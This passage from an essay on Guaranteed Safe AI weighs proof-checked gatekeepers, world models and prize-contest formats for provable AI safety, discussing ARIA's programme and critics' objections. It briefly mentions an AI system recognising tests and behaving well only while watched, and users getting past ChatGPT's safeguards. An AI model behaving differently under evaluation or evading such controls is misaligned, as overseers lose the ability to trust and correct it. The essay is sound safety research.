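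If the real pump adds 25 centimetres in ten seconds when the water pressure is high, a tank that starts at 80 will reach 105 and overflow, although every step of the proof is still valid. The tank would also overflow if the pump ran for three seconds after the gatekeeper switched it off, because the level could already be at 100 and would then rise another six centimetres. The proof also depends on an accurate level sensor, which the world model above leaves out.

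In a contest, different people would have to supply the parts, and their errors would come to light in different ways.

| Part | Who would supply it | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Organisers, with expert reviewers | Somebody finds a useless or harmful system that meets it |
| World model | Organisers, with engineers who know the equipment | Measurements contradict it, or the tank overflows |
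| Gatekeeper and proof | Entrants | The proof checker rejects the proof |
| Proof checker | Organisers | An independent checker disagrees |

The competition could not let entrants write their own world models, because every gatekeeper would be provably safe in a model where the pump never delivers any water.

The specification for the tank is also incomplete, because a gatekeeper that never runs the pump would satisfy it. The organisers could add that the level must stay above 10, but proving this would require a maximum for how much water people draw and a minimum for how much the pump delivers. A pump that can break down has no such minimum. Extending a specification can therefore require new claims about the world that somebody has to show are true.

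### Allowing for a wrong model

Organisers can allow for uncertainty by making the world model pessimistic. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework by a co-author of the 2024 paper, points out that a model's claims can be true without being exact. If the organisers don't know whether the pump adds 20 or 25 centimetres, they can assume that it adds at most 30. The gatekeeper then has to keep the pump off when the level is above 70, and the proof covers both cases. However, the AI system can then no longer top up a tank that is at 75.

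The same defence recommends a runtime monitor, which compares the real system with the model and switches to a safer mode when they disagree. If the level rose from 40 to 65 in one period, the monitor would detect a rise of more than 20 and could keep the pump off. It would not help if the pressure first increased when the tank was at 80.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to discount a proof when the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a system with a valid proof meets its specification for n steps with a probability of at least

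```
(1 − ε)^n
```

The gatekeeper makes 8,640 decisions a day. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.1% for a day but only about 4% for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year needs an ε of about three in a billion. To establish that with 95% confidence by observation alone, the organisers would have to watch one tank for about 300 years, or 300 similar tanks for a year, without seeing an error. Knowing something about the pump would help, for instance that its motor cannot exceed a certain speed. Even so, justifying the world model runs into the same problem that makes testing inadequate for software.

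### Cryptography's experience with wrong definitions

Cryptographers have proved security for decades in a much simpler setting, where the model may contain little more than messages, keys and an attacker. Some of their proofs have still failed to protect people because the definition of security left something out.

WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, uses a handshake in which two devices agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that the handshake kept the key secret, but their definition of security did not cover when a device should install it. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, which let an attacker decrypt some of the traffic. The proof was still correct, because the attacker did not need to learn the key.

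Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have compromised formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In one such attack, a program reads a row of memory cells so often that values change in a neighbouring row, which is impossible in the usual mathematical model of a computer.

Proofs are still useful despite these failures. Other researchers later proved a repaired WPA2 secure under a definition that included key installation. But the definition improved only after somebody found the attack, and for some AI risks the first failure could be too severe to learn from.

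### How far can guarantees reach?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the world-model problem rules out strong guarantees against most serious AI threats in the near term. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that bugs would not make its landing software fail, but the verification did not cover a defective transistor or the physics of the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

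His other main example is DNA. He argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people is to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed data about the body to start the simulation. Mapping a millionth of one human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

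Dickson doubts that better AI will solve this soon. AI has mostly helped with writing proofs, and modelling and specification are harder. He also asks how users of a DNA machine could know that their machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden back door or manufacturing defect.

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusion. He mainly argued that engineers should design systems so that people can verify them, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. For example, a DNA machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that had approved it, so the machine would not have to work out which sequences are harmful. The proof would then concern the signature check and the tamper-resistant hardware, while the people who sign would judge the biology.

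Requiring signatures is a good answer to a narrower question. The 2023 paper described a hypothetical AI system that would not produce a biochemical design unless the design was provably safe for humans. A machine that checks signatures would meet its guarantee even if the approving body had signed a dangerous design by mistake.

Omohundro also pointed to bridges, which engineers build reliably by following design rules. A system such as Lean could check that an AI-designed bridge follows those rules. Another participant objected that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a flaw that the rules do not forbid. This objection is serious for a contest because contests reward entrants for finding gaps in the rules, as some did in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

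*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers Dickson with an example from biology. Researchers could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins can help it through the membrane of a human cell, without simulating a body. The check would be deliberately pessimistic, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The paper concedes that the wider protective system it proposes on this basis is beyond current capabilities. On Dickson's last point, it suggests using cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a certificate to a particular machine.

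*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate in certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. They add that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. Ordinary facts like these, such as the pump's real flow rate, seem much more likely than new physics to invalidate a guarantee.

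Proponents and critics of Guaranteed Safe AI are closer on chatbots. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the framework suits them poorly, because language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. It recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. A contest limited to grids and software could therefore produce real guarantees without addressing the general-purpose systems that cause most of the concern.

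### Why a crash was enough for DARPA

DARPA's organisers avoided most of these problems because they could run the actual program and look for a crash, without a world model. An overflow would show just as clearly that the tank's guarantee had failed, and if the proof and the checker were sound, it would show that the world model was wrong. But a tank that did not overflow during a contest might still overflow later, and many systems are too dangerous or expensive to test to destruction. Organisers would then have to use a simulator, which is itself a world model and can contain the same mistakes as the one in the proof.

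### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, set out in 2024 to put the framework into practice. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan had three parts:

- a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates
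- £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning
- applications in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications

ARIA hoped that the results would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. But it later stopped the machine-learning competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, and thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. ARIA redirected the £18 million to the tools, then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

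Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The change moved the programme's demonstrations towards software, where the world model is easier to write, but it is not evidence that guarantees about physical systems are impossible. For an earlier project on pharmaceutical supply chains, a team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of models, which gives some idea of the work involved outside software.

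By late 2026, ARIA was inviting "Blue Teams" to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under explicit assumptions about what an attacker can do. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each verified system. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call, which closed on 1 July 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

If a Blue Team's proof is valid, a successful attack should reveal a mistake in the specification, the stated assumptions or the tools, whereas attacks in DARPA's contests exposed flaws in the code. Ammann expects people to focus their checking on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over writing proofs.

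## What could a grand challenge for provable AI safety look like?

A workable grand challenge would probably pay entrants to prove specific claims about a system and pay their rivals to find real failures that the proofs missed. It would suit software and some simple physical equipment. None of the five formats below would yield a mathematical guarantee about everything a large language model might do.

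### Five tests for a format

The aims that Price and colleagues set for the Cyber Grand Challenge score carry over to a contest in safety guarantees, and five tests cover most of them:

- A machine can check the answers. Otherwise the organisers need expert judges, who can handle only a few entries.
- Entrants can earn partial credit. If only complete success counts, a year without a winner tells nobody how much progress the teams made.
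- The score resists gaming. Nobody should be able to win with a useless system, a weak specification or a secret partner.
- The organisers publish a baseline to beat. They should score both the best existing tool and an entrant that does nothing, since an idle machine would have finished third in the 2016 final.
- Winning has a clear link to safety. Somebody should be able to name a system that people could rely on after the contest but not before it.

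### Programs and patches that come with proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro end their 2023 paper with a list of challenge problems. The first two are to automate formal verification and to build a large collection of correct programs with specifications and proofs. A contest could pursue both by accepting a program only if it came with a machine-checked proof. Tegmark calls this way of writing software vericoding. The summary of his November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, lists vericoding success rates of 82% in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

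Less than a year later, a Claude model had proved every program in the VeriContest benchmark, so a new contest on short programs would have little left to measure. Patches to real open-source projects would be a harder target. For example, organisers could reuse the AI Cyber Challenge's tasks and pay a large bonus for patches backed by proofs. The original results would be a baseline for ordinary patches.

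Partial credit is simple to calculate but can be misleading. Dougherty and colleagues record the share of a problem's theorems that a model proves, and their typical problem has six. A model that proved five easy theorems but not the only important one would score 83%. Their software also generated some theorems that were true of any program. When it could not determine a function's return type, it used a type with only one possible value, then generated a theorem stating that the function returned that value. The researchers filtered these out. A contest could also weight each theorem by how many existing tools fail to prove it.

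The link to AI safety is clearest when an AI agent writes code and runs it on somebody's computer. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a small-scale prototype for this setting, called proof-carrying code completions. The tool attaches a condition to every dangerous function call, and the language model has to prove that its code meets the condition, so the user does not write a specification. For file access, the condition could be that the path stays inside a permitted folder. In a case study, the tool's Dafny code provably avoided path traversal on the first attempt, a guarantee that GPT-4's Python code lacked. One case study of one kind of flaw is thin evidence. But the approach spares the user the hardest part of formal verification, because somebody has to write the conditions only once for each dangerous operation.

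### Larger neural networks and richer properties

VNN-COMP's organisers could extend their existing neural network contest to larger models. The 2024 forum post *Provably Safe AI* summarises a discussion between Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, both co-authors of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, and lists projects they would like to see. Commenters on the post disagree about whether verification methods could keep up with larger models.

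One project is a library of machine-learning methods with provable bounds on their behaviour. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who argued in a talk that verification is overrated, offered to bet that nobody would produce useful bounds. He pointed out that the same model can give slightly different answers because graphics processors do not always behave identically from run to run and models use different number formats. Omohundro replied that a proof only has to give a range that certainly contains the exact answer.

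Such ranges can become uselessly wide, as the first bound did for the toy network in the section on verification contests. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges gives tighter bounds, but splitting 3,072 inputs into ten pieces each would create 10^3072 cases. The excess width also compounds from layer to layer. If each of 100 layers made the range twice as wide as it should be, the final range would be about 10^30 times too wide. Better methods track how values depend on each other, but they need much more computation. One commenter expected simple ranges to be worthless for a model such as Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters.

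The same commenter suspected that an adversary who controlled a large model's rounding errors could steer it into dangerous behaviour. If so, the claim that the model is safe under all rounding errors is false, and a contest would have to accept weaker claims, such as ones that treat rounding errors as random.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a different task. Organisers would train a network on the output of a known algorithm, such as one for sorting lists, and entrants would have to recover the algorithm from the network. People could then run the recovered program, with a proof, instead of the network. Because the organisers know the original algorithm, a checker could compare it with the recovered program. But anyone who has the network can run it, see that it sorts lists and write an ordinary sorting program without examining its internals. The contest would then reward guessing what a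 network does, which is much harder for a language model than for a sorter.

### A certified gatekeeper in a simulated plant

Dalrymple and colleagues count a proven upper bound on the probability of failure as a guarantee. ARIA originally planned to apply gatekeepers to physical systems, and *Provably Safe AI* adds the idea of "digital twins", accurate simulations of real systems. A contest could combine these ideas. For example, an entrant could submit a gatekeeper for a simulated plant, such as the water tank from the previous section, with a proof that the tank overflows on at most a stated share of days. The organisers would then run the gatekeeper in conditions the entrant had not seen.

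Suppose an entrant states a bound of one overflow per 1,000 days. The organisers simulate 10,000 days and reject the entry if the tank overflows on more than 20 of them. If the true rate equals the stated bound, they should see about ten overflows and would wrongly reject the entry about once in 600 contests. If the true rate is three times the bound, they should see about 30, and the entry would pass only about 4% of the time. Tighter bounds need more simulation, so a bound of one overflow per million days would take ten million simulated days.

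Tests of real equipment can rarely provide that much evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure.

If the hidden simulator followed the published world model exactly, the tests could only confirm what the proof had already established. They become informative when conditions vary, for instance when the pump delivers more water than usual. The organisers could let each entrant choose how much variation its proof covers, such as a pump that adds up to 20, 25 or 30 centimetres per period, and give more points for a wider range. They would also score how much water the tank supplies, so overly cautious gatekeepers would lose points and one that never ran the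 pump would score nothing.

Unlike ordinary testing, this format doesn't depend on the AI system behaving the same way in tests and in use, because a proof about the gatekeeper covers every request the system could make. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

### A bet about an unpickable lock

The simplest physical project in *Provably Safe AI* is a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Its designers would build a mathematical model of the lock and of the ways to pick it, then prove that none of those ways works. Even an unskilled burglar can open many front doors by tapping a bump key, a filed-down key, with a mallet. Omohundro proposed separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, because today's locks do both at once and lockpickers exploit this.

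Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an invitation to co-author the framework paper, called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach. He staked $10,000 against $1,000 from one of its supporters, apparently Goldhaber, on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three copies of it.
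- If the locks exist, the supporter wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick one and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity.

The design also had to allow at least 1,000 different keys, and lockpickers could study it in advance. At these stakes, the supporter needed at least a one in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%, to break even. He later estimated his chance at below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. The first deadline is the end of December 2026.

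A contest to build the lock would leave little room for partial credit, because a lock either resists picking or fails. Organisers could partly solve this by listing classes of tool and awarding points for each class that a lock withstands. A proof checker could verify the design, but testing the physical lock would require lockpickers. People would also argue about what counts as picking. One commenter asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts, would count as a pick. Another wanted to exclude a robot arm that took the key from the owner's pocket. Organisers would also have to check that the right key still worked, since a lock welded shut would be impossible to pick.

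Building such a lock would show that proofs can cover moving parts as well as code. This matters to Tegmark and Omohundro because they want DNA synthesis machines and AI chips to run on hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. A successful lock would not show anything about how an AI system behaves.

### Attacking systems that somebody has already proved safe

The lock bet depends on experts attacking a design that already has a proof, and the same arrangement would suit software. *Provably Safe AI* lists an adversarial process for improving specifications and a prize system that resists exploitation among its ingredients. ARIA plans to hire a partner to attack its Blue Teams' verified software. In a contest, rival teams would attack the software and earn points for doing so.

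A dispute in early 2026 shows what such attacks can uncover. CE Labs develops libcrux, a cryptographic library with formally verified parts, and had written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) then reported three errors. Two were in the mathematical specification of an encryption method, and one was in a correctness proof documented as complete. Days later, Symbolic Software (2026) described another wrong specification in the library's digital signature code. It made some of the proofs' assumptions logically false, which undermined the proofs.

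This is one side's account. Symbolic Software also complains that CE Labs blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith, and says that CE Labs later fixed two further errors in the running code. A contest would need a way to settle such disputes automatically, and the simplest is to count only attacks that cause a visible failure in the running system. Under that rule, a mistake in a specification would earn nothing until somebody used it to cause such a failure.

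### A scoring rule with numbers

The following rule is an illustration. The task is to write a program that unpacks archive files, and an entrant can make up to three claims about it:

- It never reads or writes memory it shouldn't.
- It always finishes within a stated number of instructions.
- It never changes a file outside the target folder.

Each entrant writes the formal version of its claims, lists its assumptions about the operating system and submits a proof of each claim. The proof checker discards any claim without a valid proof. The organisers then publish all the programs, claims and assumptions, and the teams have eight weeks to attack each other's entries. An attack is an archive that makes the real program break one of the three rules when it runs on the organisers' test machine. The organisers detect the failure with a sanitizer, an instruction counter and a comparison of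 the files before and after the run.

```
claim that survives:        +10 × usefulness
claim that a rival breaks:  −40
breaking a rival's claim:   +30, shared if several teams do it

usefulness = share of hidden ordinary archives unpacked correctly,
             or 0 if the share is below 0.8
```

Suppose one team's model of the operating system contains only plain folders, and the team proves that every file lands inside the target folder. A rival sends an archive that first creates a symbolic link, a name that points to another place on the disk. The link is called `photos` and points to a system folder. The next item in the archive is a file called `photos/a.txt`, which the program writes into the system folder. The proof is valid, but the team's world model left out links.

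The table assumes that the first three entrants unpack every ordinary archive correctly.

| Entrant | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Proves all three claims, loses none and is the only team to break one rival claim | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| Modest | Proves two claims and leaves out the third | 20 |
| Overconfident | Proves three claims, but the link breaks one | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| Idle | Submits a standard program with no claims | 0 |
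| Trivially safe | Proves all three claims for a program that rejects every archive | 0 |

The calculation for VNN-COMP carries over to these numbers. With q again the chance that a claim is wrong and d the chance that a rival exposes a wrong claim, the expected score is

```
10(1 − qd) − 40qd = 10 − 50qd
```

which is positive if q × d is below 1/5. If rivals expose every wrong claim, a team needs to be more than 80% sure. If they expose only half, 60% is enough. The reward for attackers is therefore as important as the penalty, because it encourages them to look.

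An entrant could make its proof easier by assuming something false, for instance that no archive contains a link. This would not protect its score, because the attacks run on the real machine. A thoroughly tested program with a worthless proof is harder to catch. Rivals would find no failure, and the entrant would earn 30 points for testing alone. The organisers could require assumptions that a computer can evaluate, and compare them with recordings of real runs. An assumption that no real operating system satisfies would fail as soon as a recording included the relevant system call. But an entrant could still assume that the operating system never writes outside the target folder, which would be true of every ordinary recording, so somebody would have to read the assumptions and reject that one.

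### Can colluding teams beat the rule?

A team could try the "sock puppet" trick that DARPA guarded against, secretly controlling a second team and "discovering" back doors in its program. If the second team made three false claims, the first would earn 90 points for breaking them and the second would lose 120. Together they would lose 30 points, but this would deter them only if the lost points cost the second team money. The organisers would therefore have to pay prizes by the point and collect a deposit worth 40 points per claim in advance. If they gave a fixed prize for first place and took no deposit, the first team would gain 90 points and the second would lose no money.

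Deposits would exclude many university groups, because at $1,000 a point a team would need $120,000 to make three claims. The organisers could instead inspect the finalists in person, as DARPA did in 2016.

Teams could also collude by keeping quiet. A team whose claim fails loses 50 points, because it forfeits the 10 it would have earned and pays the penalty of 40. A rival who has found the flaw earns 30 by reporting it. Both would be better off if the first team secretly paid the rival 40 to say nothing. The organisers could prevent this by raising the reward for breaking a claim above 50, but then it would pay to enter a second team with a back door, which loses only 40. No single reward prevents both kinds of collusion:

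```
no profit from secret second teams:   reward ≤ penalty
no profit from buying silence:        reward ≥ penalty + points for the claim
```

More attackers would discourage teams from trading points for rivals' silence about a flaw. If two rivals found the flaw independently, a team would have to give up at least 60 points to keep both quiet, more than the 50 it would save. The organisers could also hire their own attackers.

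After each round, the organisers could publish the successful attacks and add the missing facts, such as the existence of links, to a shared model of the operating system. A team's mistakes would then improve the next round's proofs even if that team lost.

### How the formats compare

| Format | What a machine can check | Partial credit | Baseline | Link to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-backed programs and patches | Everything except whether the specification is right | Each theorem or patch | Strong, and rising fast | Good for code that AI systems write |
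| Neural network verification | Counterexamples, and proofs if the rules require them | Each property | Existing tools on small networks | Direct, but only for narrow properties |
| Gatekeeper in a simulated plant | The proof and the simulated failures | Tighter bounds, wider conditions | Simple hand-written gatekeepers | Good for equipment that resembles the simulator |
| Unpickable lock | The design, but not the metal | Little | Ordinary locks | Indirect |
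| Attack and defence | The proofs and the attacks | Each claim | Zero for an idle or useless entrant | Good for software, and it exposes wrong assumptions |

The strongest case is for the attack–defence contest, because it pays people to find mistakes in specifications and world models that a proof checker cannot find. It could also include the gatekeeper contest if rivals were allowed to search for realistic conditions in which a certified gatekeeper fails. Its main weakness is that its score depends on how hard the rivals looked.

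### The case against a prize

Critics could object that a prize would reward what is easy to specify instead of what is dangerous. Each contest above needs a precisely defined failure, such as an overflow or a file in the wrong place. Hatfield-Dodds set a harder exercise of writing a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking biologist Kevin Esvelt's research. This is difficult because harmful and protective research can involve many of the same steps. Another commenter, who had worked in cryptography, recalled that researchers there took decades to define much simpler ideas. He also doubted that proving voting systems or prediction markets correct would do anything about AI-designed biological weapons.

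Tegmark and Omohundro reply that easily specified properties, particularly in cybersecurity, could still bring very large gains in safety. That is a good reason to hold a cybersecurity contest on verified software, but the organisers would mislead people if they presented the winner as evidence that AI systems in general are safe.

A prize may also teach us little about the most capable models. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. None of the five formats would prove that this will not happen to the next model. Omohundro accepts that bounding the behaviour of such models directly may not be worthwhile, and would instead require a program or control policy with a safety proof for each dangerous task. A commenter replied that this would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every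 potentially dangerous use.

Much of this disagreement is about how many dangerous uses of AI a gate can check. A gate can check a coding agent's access to files because the operating system already handles each request, but it can't check a chatbot's advice to a person, because the harm depends on what the person does next. A prize could establish how burdensome a gate on file access would be, which would be useful evidence for both sides.

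Goldhaber and Omohundro recommend preparing for future AI tools rather than building large systems with current ones, since a later tool might produce in an afternoon what now takes a software team a year. On that argument, a prize for proofs would pay for work that will soon take little effort. The money would have more lasting value if it paid for specifications, failure detectors and tested world models, which researchers would still need with better provers.

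Tegmark and Omohundro give a more general argument for continuing to pursue proofs. They reason that a computer has only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find it. This holds only within the mathematical model, and it concerns whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found one. A safe system's shortest proof might be far too long to write down, so an unclaimed prize would not show that a system was unsafe.

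Finally, winning methods would have to reach the systems that people use. One commenter estimated that replacing vulnerable infrastructure with provably safe versions would take at least five to ten years of work on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance. Omohundro answered that AI systems would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but expected delays in persuading programmers to change their habits and in rebuilding physical equipment, neither of which a contest score would measure.
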